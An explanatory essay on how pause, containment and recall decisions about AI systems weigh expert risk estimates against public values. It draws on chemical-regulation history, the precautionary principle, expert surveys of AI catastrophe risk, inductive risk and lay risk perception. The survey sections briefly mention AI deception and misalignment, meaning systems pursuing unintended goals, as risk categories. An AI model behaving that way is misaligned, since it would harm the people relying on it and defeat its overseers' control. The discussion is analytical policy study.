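# Weighing expert risk estimates against public values when AI systems are paused, contained or recalled

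## The three decisions and what goes into them

Developers and governments have three main ways to hold back an artificial intelligence (AI) system that they think may do serious harm: pausing, containing or recalling it. They usually act on a risk estimate, which is an expert statement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, in numbers or in grades such as "high" and "critical". All three decisions require such an estimate, but it is not enough to settle any of them. Engineers can measure how often a model helps a tester break into a computer network, but not how much of that danger other people should accept in exchange for a better programming tool. Regulators of chemicals, food and nuclear power faced the same difficulty decades earlier, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

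### Pause, containment and recall

A pause is a temporary stop to the training, testing, internal use or release of an AI system. Training is the long and costly computation that produces a model. A pause is like a builder stopping work on a half-finished block of flats because an engineer doubts the foundations. The builder pays for idle cranes and future tenants wait longer, but nobody has to move out. Work can restart the morning after the engineer's doubts are resolved, but the lost months can't be recovered.

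Containment limits what a system can reach or who can use it, while the system keeps running. Prescription medicines work this way. Patients with a prescription can get the drug, and everyone else goes without, including some people who would have used it safely. The burden therefore falls mainly on those outside the limit. A regulator can loosen or tighten the limit by degrees, which makes containment the easiest of the three decisions to adjust. However, the dangerous system still exists, and if the limit fails, tightening it afterwards does not undo the harm.

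A recall is the withdrawal of a system that people already use, by its developer or on a government's order, as happened in 2026 to Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. When a car maker recalls a car, it pays for the repair, but owners who rely on the car have to get to work without it. By the time the maker returns the car, some owners will have missed shifts they can't get back, and some will have bought another make. Switching an AI model back on may be technically trivial, but a recall is still the hardest of the three decisions to undo for the people who depended on the model.

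A single measure can fit more than one of these definitions. If a developer withdraws a model from the public but lets a few vetted laboratories keep it, the measure is a recall for the public and containment for the laboratories. The two groups' losses differ, so it helps to identify who is in which position when assessing any measure.

### Four questions inside each decision

Anyone who decides to pause, contain or recall a system has answered four questions, whether or not they noticed doing so:

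- How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be?
- How much risk is acceptable?
- Who bears the risk, and who gains from taking it?
- Who may decide?

Evidence can in principle establish how likely and how bad a harm is, although the data are often too thin, but it cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, illustrated this in *Understanding Risk* (National Academies Press, 1996). It compared a 30 percent lifetime risk of cancer for one person with a 15 percent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.30 in both cases. Someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent between them, while someone who objects to putting a large risk on one person will not, and no further measurement could show either to be mistaken. The committee made the same point about whether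 losing one more wetland matters more than losing ten jobs, or ten thousand. Researchers can find out which trade-offs people prefer, but evidence about people's values does not by itself settle whose preference an official should follow.

Who bears the risk and who gains is partly a factual question. Economists and epidemiologists can trace how the costs and harms are distributed, but whether that distribution is fair is a moral question. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) also describes a practical problem. People who lose from a restriction can easily identify themselves and put fairly concrete figures on their losses, while the people it saves can rarely be identified. The report was about chemicals, but the same problem arises when an AI model is paused. Customers waiting for the model know they are affected, but someone who would have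 been the victim of an attack never finds out. Officials who listen only to those who come forward will therefore hear mostly from people the restriction hurts.

Who may decide is a matter of law and political principle, because evidence can show who holds a power but not who ought to hold it. When US regulators moved towards taking the sweetener saccharin off the market, Congress passed special legislation to prevent it. That dispute was about authority as much as toxicology. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, found that in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments, so the same company set the limit and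 judged whether it had exceeded it. The comparison predates the AI laws of 2026.

### Assessment and management

The standard way of separating facts from values goes back to the 1983 report often called the Red Book. Congress requested it after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Some critics feared that agencies were letting policy distort their science and proposed moving the scientific work to a separate organisation.

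The committee divided regulation into two elements. Risk assessment is the use of the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management is the weighing of policy alternatives and the choice among them, where social, economic and political concerns come in alongside the assessment. A full assessment has four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does this chemical cause this health effect at all?
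2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of the effect change with the amount of exposure?
3. Exposure assessment: how much exposure do people actually have, before or after controls?
4. Risk characterization: what is the resulting risk to people, and how uncertain is it?

Chemical risk assessment can be roughly adapted to AI. An assessor would ask whether a model can help with a given kind of attack, how the danger grows with the amount of help, who can access the model, and how large the overall risk is. The second question, which corresponds to dose-response, fits AI least well because attackers, unlike chemicals, look for ways around safeguards.

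The Red Book describes risk assessment as partly a matter of judgement. At the time, fewer than 30 agents were definitely linked to cancer in humans, while about 1,500 were reported to cause it in animals, and laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances. Assessors had to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as which mathematical curve to use when inferring the effect of a small dose from that of a large one. The National Research Council committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and accepted that they could involve policy judgement as well as science. It wanted agencies to write them down, state the basis for each, and submit major assessments to independent review.

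The committee also rejected the proposal to move assessors into a separate organisation, arguing that this would not give them better data and would make them slower to answer the regulators who needed their work. It recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and regulatory decisions, with the two groups still talking to each other. A developer whose safety team and release managers share an office can still follow the Red Book's advice, but it fails to do so if readers cannot tell which parts of the written assessment are findings and which reflect a wish to release.

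### From a sequence to a loop

In practice, scientists at many agencies assessed the risk and summarised their findings, and then officials decided. The 1996 committee thought this sequence had failed in the most contested cases, and it blamed the framing of the question more than the quality of the answers.

It gives the example of a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, that had been in dispute for over a decade. Repeated risk studies had not won over several local groups, including public health officials, and test burns meant to reduce the uncertainty only made the controversy worse. Some residents feared that an incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste, which no study of emissions could address. Others objected that if the definitive analysis waited for the test burns, the owners would by then have spent so much on the plant that government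 could hardly refuse it, whatever the results. The second objection applies almost unchanged to AI, because a developer who looks for dangerous abilities only after paying for a large training run has created the same pressure to approve.

The remedy in the National Academies Press volume combines analysis with deliberation. Analysis is the use of rigorous, replicable methods by experts to answer factual questions. Deliberation is the discussion, reflection and persuasion through which people raise issues, come to understand them and reach decisions. Deliberation frames the analysis, analysis informs the deliberation, and participants repeat the process when either produces something new. Officials, scientists and people with a stake in the outcome all take part before anyone fixes the question, not only once a summary is ready for them.

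A negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 illustrates the loop. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to limit the by-products of chlorine and other disinfectants, and it invited the interested parties to negotiate the rule with help from a technical committee. They soon found that nobody knew enough about untreated water in different regions to predict what would happen if suppliers disinfected less. So they proposed a provisional limit, a second rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limit a few years later. The talks changed what scientists measured, and the parties expected the rule to be revised in light of the results.

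More of the older scheme survived than the word "replaced" suggests. The 1996 committee still found the distinction between assessment and management useful for shielding scientists from political pressure and for keeping the size of a risk separate from the cost of dealing with it. It gave up the rigid split and the idea that officials can decide what to analyse without asking the people concerned. It did not want a public forum for every permit, since it thought extensive participation was worthwhile only occasionally and routine procedures were good enough for many repeated decisions. In a later chapter of the National Academies Press volume, the committee admitted that many of its examples had never been carefully evaluated and that no clear definition of success existed. Its argument that values enter early seems to me logically sound, but it had less support for its claim that this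 process yields better decisions.

### Precaution, weak and strong

Both committees assumed that someone has time to assess the risk. Precaution applies when the harm may be serious and the evidence is not yet conclusive. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, notes that formulations of the precautionary principle range from very weak to very strong, and people who argue about the principle often have different versions in mind.

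Governments agreed to the weak form of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, they may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still wait for other reasons, for instance because a measure would cost too much.

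The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent, who must show that the product is safe before others are exposed to it. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a research paper for the European Parliament, describes a "maximal" reading on which authorities must regulate until someone proves the absence of a hazard. It also reports that most experts do not think precaution in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

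The European Union's position lies between the two. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (European Commission, 2000) notes that European law already treats drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until their makers show otherwise. It accepts that governments might shift the burden of proof to producers in other cases too, but not as a general rule. It also says that precautionary measures should be proportionate, follow a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible, and be open to review as the science improves, and that doing nothing could sometimes be the right response.

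Suppose that testers find disputed signs that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Under the weak form, a government may order a pause while the dispute goes on, or may decide that funding more tests is enough. Under the strong form, the model stays unreleased until its developer has made the case that it is safe. But no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never do harm, and the European Commission warned against aiming at zero risk, so anyone who adopts the strong form still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The weak form does not specify how much evidence should trigger action. The 1996 committee observed that even the usual statistical assumption, that an activity is harmless until the data show otherwise, favours those who want to carry on. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk.

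The burden of proof also tends to shift once a product is on sale. In most cases, European consumers must then demonstrate a danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the communication, although authorities may use precaution to stop distribution or order a withdrawal. If a developer must prove safety before release, the burden may therefore pass to its critics afterward, even though the evidence is the same.

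### Three sources of legitimacy

Pausing, containing or recalling an AI system will leave somebody worse off, and so will refusing to act. A decision is legitimate if it gives the people who dislike it a reason to accept it. Legitimacy can come from who took part, how they made the decision, and how well it worked. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. The European Commission touched on all three when it argued that open procedures and early involvement of interested parties would help officials take "legitimate measures" likely to achieve the protection society had chosen.

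Legitimacy and acceptance are different, though easy to confuse. The 1996 committee gave three reasons for letting the public take part in risk decisions: government should have the consent of the governed, people without technical training often know things that specialists have missed, and participation may reduce conflict and build trust. Only the third reason is about acceptance, which good public relations might secure without giving anyone a say. The first is about who took part in the decision, and the second is that local knowledge makes the measure more likely to work.

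The three sources are not equally available for every measure. A developer that must pause a system urgently because of a dangerous fault cannot consult the public first, so it has to justify the pause initially on procedure, by showing that it had published its rules beforehand, followed them, and given its reasons. Results are of limited help, because if no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one or there may have been none to prevent. A recall provides more evidence, because people have already used the system and can report both the harm it did and what they lost when it was withdrawn.

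## Reading a technical risk estimate

A developer deciding whether to pause a model cannot measure the risk directly. Its staff start with test results and reach an estimate like "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" through a series of inferences. Anyone relying on the estimate needs to know which parts of it come from measurement and which from the staff's judgment.

### From a test to a severity

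Suppose testers let a new model try 100 times to break into a mock company network, and it succeeds 30 times. The measured success rate is 30 percent and, allowing for the margin of error, the true rate for this network and set-up is probably between 22 and 40 percent. But the testers chose the network, the tools and the time limit, and with a longer limit the model might have succeeded 60 times.

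Testers have to infer a capability from the result, meaning what the model could do outside the test. Real companies employ people who notice intruders, which makes an attack harder, but they also leave old machines unpatched, which makes it easier. Failures are especially hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found a way to elicit it. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of developers' safety policies, reports Anthropic's admission that confidently ruling out some dangerous capabilities has become harder and can require more subjective assessments than the company would like.

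A capability harms nobody until someone uses it or the system acts on it, so the assessors also need a scenario describing who attacks whom, by what route, and what might stop them. Testing the model alone cannot supply this scenario, and people most easily skip a step when constructing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation would not imply human extinction, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An argument that AI could cause extinction must therefore also explain what would kill the survivors.

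Then the assessors attach a probability to the scenario. If 200 criminal groups a year attack hospital networks, and the model raises their success rate from 2 to 3 percent, the result is two more successful attacks a year. Crime records might support the 2 percent, but the 3 percent is a judgement based on the tests. A harm with no precedent has no records, so its probability is only somebody's degree of belief. Informed people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that government restrictions were near, while others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

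Severity is the last link. Doctors could estimate how many patients would die if a hospital lost its computers for a week. But putting deaths, lost money and stolen medical records on one scale requires a value judgement about how bad each is compared with the others.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on the probability and severity of 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

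For each risk, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

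Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill in designing weapons, came highest at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10 percent:

- dangerous capabilities, 12 percent
- weapons and cyberattacks, 12 percent
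- environmental harm, 12 percent
- inequality and unemployment, 11 percent
- centralisation of power, 11 percent

All 24 stayed at 5 percent or more. The figure for AI misalignment, where systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent.

The experts never estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and adding these figures up would not give it. That chance would be about 46 percent if the five risks above were independent, but it could be as low as 12 percent if the same disaster lay behind all of them. Saeri and colleagues warn against assuming independence, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

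The drop from 21.5 to 12 percent between the two scenarios shows that the panel thought effort would help, but it is not an estimate of what any particular pause or restriction would achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, and they acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind, such as mandatory insurance or a treaty.

The paper is inconsistent about what 10 percent means. A footnote describes it as a reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold", but the conclusion calls it unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. That judgment may be right, but it depends on how much risk people should tolerate, and deciding that was not the panel's job.

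### Surveys of extinction and disempowerment

The best-known figures on AI catastrophe come from a mass survey with a single round. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Because of their age, the answers are now mainly of historical interest. One question, answered by 1,321 researchers, was about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Kestin and Soares (2026) reused this question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

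The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14 percent. The median describes the typical respondent, but the mean is the better summary for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right.

The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 straight to 10. The smaller change in the mean suggests that this may have happened here. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, and their answers were 21 months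 old when they were published.

Two later polls are smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the probability between 60 and 80 percent. Others thought it low, and a third group, which an average would leave out, answered that nobody knows enough to give a number.

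| Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Open | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Open | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or equivalent | 5 years | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
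| Nordic experts | Extinction or similar loss of control | To 2050 | Very low to 80%; some declined |
| AI researchers, October 2026 | "Catastrophe" | This century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |

Individual statements are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave 50 percent with no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25 percent, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as meaning something going "really quite catastrophically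 wrong", including misuse by people and states. Because Amodei and Hubinger are estimating different things, they may disagree more or less than their figures suggest.

### What a wide spread allows

When experts' answers range from near zero to 80 percent, an official is not justified in settling on the middle, or in ignoring the experts because they disagree so much. The surveys show that a large share of the people who build and study these systems do not regard the risk of catastrophe as negligible, and that no established method exists to prove them right or wrong. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable to him.

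An official can test the decision against the whole range of estimates. If a two-week pause would be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent and also at 50 percent, the experts' disagreement doesn't matter for that pause. If the answer changes within that range, the useful next step is to find out which assumption divides the experts and whether a test could check it.

None of these surveys was about a particular model. A researcher who believes that AI has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster can still see no reason to delay next month's release, and one who thinks the overall risk is tiny can want a faulty system switched off today. The respondents also disagreed on a remedy. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 34 percent wanted faster global progress over the following five years, 34 percent wanted it slower, and 29 percent preferred the current pace.

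A risk estimate also depends on who is on the panel. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk by Soares on his book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Of those who had previously heard little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to come, so its initial median is weak evidence of what other people think, and an event of about an hour was enough to change it.

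The Delphi panel had better credentials, but some members had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may be unusually worried. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. An organiser who recruits general AI researchers, rather than people who study the danger because they take it seriously, may get a panel that has not studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

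Developers' assessments of their own models are useful because they address a specific system. Under OpenAI's policy as of June 2026, Samadi writes, staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on whether the safeguards reduced the danger enough. An internal group advised on the remaining risk, and the company's leadership could accept that risk and release the model. At Anthropic, internal experts drafted the risk reports, and the chief executive was among those who approved them. These people know the model better than anyone outside the company, but they also gain the most from its release. A developer's warning that delays its own product therefore deserves more trust than its assurance that the product is safe, although a warning can also be good advertising for a powerful product. Outside reviewers reduce this conflict of interest if they see the underlying tests as well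 as the published summary.

### Values that enter unannounced

Two honest assessors with the same test results can publish different risk estimates, because an estimate depends on several choices that assessors often leave unstated.

One choice behind a risk estimate is which harms to count and how to compare them. The Delphi study put $100 billion in losses at the same level as 1 million deaths, or $100,000 per death. OpenAI's policy, as Samadi summarises it, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or roughly $100 million per death. Neither group meant to put a price on a life, and Saeri and colleagues say their categories may not be equivalent. But the two scales differ by a factor of about a thousand, so a financial crash with few deaths would look far worse relative to a lethal epidemic on the Delphi scale than on OpenAI's.

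The baseline matters as much when someone claims that a model adds little risk. In the hospital example, the model raised attackers' success rate from 2 to 3 percent, which meant two extra successful attacks a year. If a rival's model already raises the rate to 2.8 percent, releasing the new one adds only 0.2 points, or one attack every two and a half years. Each developer can truthfully report a small addition while the total keeps growing. Comparing the model with a world without AI would show the total, but it would also attribute competitors' contributions to one developer. Who should be held responsible for the shared part is a question of fairness.

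A risk estimate also needs a time span. If the danger stayed constant, a 10 percent risk over five years would be about 2 percent a year and 88 percent over a century. A 10 percent risk over a century would be only about half a percent over five years. Constant danger is an unrealistic assumption for AI, but the calculation shows how much the time span matters. A short span also leaves out people who would be harmed later.

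A risk estimate often counts only the losses included in its rating scale. The Delphi scale did not directly include harm to animals or to AI systems. The study also left out the costs and side effects of mitigation, so its results would not reflect harm to a patient whose treatment was delayed by a pause. That is reasonable for a ranking of dangers, but a case for restriction also needs to consider the harm that restriction could cause.

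Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. Its developer can truthfully report that testers found no evidence of the ability. But a model that succeeds one time in seven would also fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. One side has to carry the burden of proof, and whether 20 failures are enough depends on which side that is.

### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that value judgements are part of science itself. Rudner reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Because no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch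 of belt buckles is free of defects. In the same way, 20 failed attempts might be enough to conclude that a model cannot write convincing spam, but not enough to conclude that it cannot help make a pathogen.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others, rather than accept or reject the hypothesis themselves. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. On this view, the testers would report that the model's success rate could plausibly be anything up to about 14 percent, and an official would decide whether that was tolerable.

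Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey disagreed, because being 5 percent confident of something is not the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. He has a good case on that narrow point, but a later reply to him was stronger than Rudner's.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), looked at the choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. In her example, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Calling the doubtful ones malignant risks needless regulation, while calling them benign risks missing a real danger. AI testers face similar borderline cases, such as whether to count a break-in when a human gave the model a hint,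 or how to treat a run in which the model refused to try. When such a choice makes a difference to the result, they should calculate it both ways and publish both. They cannot do this for every choice, so they still have to judge which errors are serious enough to report.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful because a probability with its range leaves more of the decision to the decision-maker than a label such as "safe" does, but it doesn't make the estimate free of values. Rudner's argument, in turn, doesn't allow assessors to report whatever they would like to be true. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. For example, a tester may ask for 200 more trials because a mistake could kill people, but she may not record a failure as a success because she favours a pause.

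### Questions to put to an estimate

A decision-maker who receives an estimate can ask its authors:

- What did you observe, and at which step did you begin to infer?
- What exactly is the harm, by what date, and assuming what safeguards and policies?
- Added compared with what?
- Who would be harmed, and whose losses did you leave out?
- Who chose the experts or ran the tests, and what do they gain from the answer?
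- Which borderline cases did you have to classify, and would the result change if you had classified them differently?
- What finding would make you halve the estimate, or double it?

It is a bad sign when an estimate reaches the reader without its definition. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction, described the AI Impacts result as a median 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Time spans get lost as easily. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, but the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

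Decision-makers should also be wary of a single figure without a range, a "no evidence" claim that omits the number of attempts, and an average across people who were answering different questions. Close agreement alone should not reassure them either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among human experts. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they may agree only because they learned the same published numbers. People on a panel can also agree because they have all read the last survey.

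## Why experts and publics judge the same risk differently

Experts can agree on a risk estimate and still fail to persuade the people who would bear the risk. Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to adjust patients' drug doses at night. The engineers expect it to cause one death every ten years, which is fewer than tired doctors cause now, but many patients still object. Some think the estimate is too low. Some accept it but would miss having a doctor look in on them. Some complain that the hospital keeps the savings while they take the risk, and that nobody asked them. Others ignore the estimate because the engineers' company misled them last year.

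These patients disagree with the engineers about the facts, what counts as harm, fairness, consent and trust. More testing might satisfy those who doubt the estimate, but it won't help those who wanted to be consulted. A leaflet from the company may only annoy those who distrust it.

| Disagreement about | Question that helps to identify it | Response that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Would the two sides still disagree if they accepted the same estimate? | More tests, or a forecast that both sides agree how to check |
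| What counts as harm | Which losses does the estimate leave out? | A broader assessment |
| Fairness and consent | Would people accept the risk if they could refuse it, or shared the gains? | A right to opt out, compensation, or a different distribution of the risk |
| Trust | Would the same claim convince them if somebody else made it? | Independent checks, or a different institution in charge |

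Most disputes have several of these causes. People may also argue about the facts when something else bothers them, because a hearing limited to error rates gives them no other way to object.

### Risks people choose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk society accepts from the risks it already tolerated. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefit, measured by what people spent on it or what it added to their income. For a similar benefit, people accepted roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

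The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on measuring risk per hour. If someone skis for 50 hours a year but lives near a power station for all 8,760 hours, a thousandfold difference per hour shrinks to about sixfold over the year.

A deeper problem is Starr's assumption that society had reached acceptable balances between risk and benefit through trial, error and correction. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it, or have no power to stop it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, rated 30 activities and technologies and judged many of the existing risks too high. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood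 or hard to control. These features tend to occur together, so consent alone can't be assumed to explain the difference Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

Still, consent clearly matters to people, and it complicates decisions about AI. A coding model that programmers choose to use can also help attackers harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how four groups ranked the same 30 hazards from most to least risky. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club put it eighth, and professional risk assessors put it 20th. The assessors ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd. The groups were small (40 League members, 30 students, 25 club members and 15 experts), and all the laypeople came from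 Eugene, Oregon. But when other researchers repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later with a more varied group of Americans, the order of the hazards had barely changed.

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. The laypeople's rankings did not, and ignorance of the death tolls was only part of the reason. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk even though they thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. Many of them expected tens of thousands of deaths in a disastrous year. They may have had the facts wrong about how bad or how likely such a year was, but how much weight to give the worst case is a question of values.

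Slovic found that two groups of characteristics accounted for most of the pattern in how the public judges risks. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, or unfair in who bears it. They regard it as unknown when it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects, or poorly understood by science. Dread had the stronger influence, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. A powerful AI system whose developers cannot fully predict its behaviour could easily score high on both.

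### Cultural identity

People in the same country, with access to the same news, fear opposite things, and dread cannot explain why. For *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 US adults and grouped them by their attitudes to hierarchy and to individual freedom. These cultural groups disagreed most about climate change risk among respondents who scored highest on science and mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect if the disagreement came from ignorance.

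Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so people have a reason to use their knowledge to defend their group's view. In an earlier experiment, he and two colleagues described fictional scientists with excellent credentials to 1,500 adults. Respondents were more willing to regard a scientist as an expert when his conclusion matched the view common in their cultural group. People who appear to disagree about facts may therefore disagree about whom to trust.

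The 2012 survey measured associations, so it could not prove that identity caused the beliefs. American politicians had also fought over its subject for years, so the same divisions may not appear over every new technology.

### The case that public concern is often error

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm, legislation and cautious technical assumptions reinforce one another until regulators spend large sums on tiny risks. One of his examples was a waste site in New Hampshire, a swamp where no children played. It was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Further cleanup costing $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days.

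Money spent reducing one risk could have protected people from another. Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated in 1996 that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year at no extra cost by moving money between 185 life-saving measures. In their 1990 article *Risk within Reason*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued that society worried too much about unlikely but vivid dangers and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little about cars and diet. Fear can also lead people to choose a more dangerous option. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads within a year as a result.

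The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people with strong feelings about an outcome often neglect its probability. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which students would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threatened loss was $20 in cash, the amounts were $1 and $18. In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of a book by Slovic, Sunstein accepted that people may reasonably care about consent and fairness, but argued that when they disagree with experts, it is usually because they have the facts wrong.

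### The case that experts leave things out

Slovic argued that public attitudes contain "wisdom as well as error". People can think it worse to lose a town of a thousand people than a thousand people scattered across a country, or object more to a risk that others impose for profit than to one they choose for fun, without making an arithmetical mistake.

Experts also make mistakes. In a test from the 1970s that Slovic and his colleagues often cited, seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before it collapsed. Each gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the actual height, and all seven ranges missed. If their confidence had been justified and their errors independent, all seven would miss less than 1 percent of the time. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals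 as safer than those at universities did. Brian Wynne, a sociologist known for his study of sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident, argued that experts often assume institutions will behave as promised, and that people with long experience of those institutions may know better.

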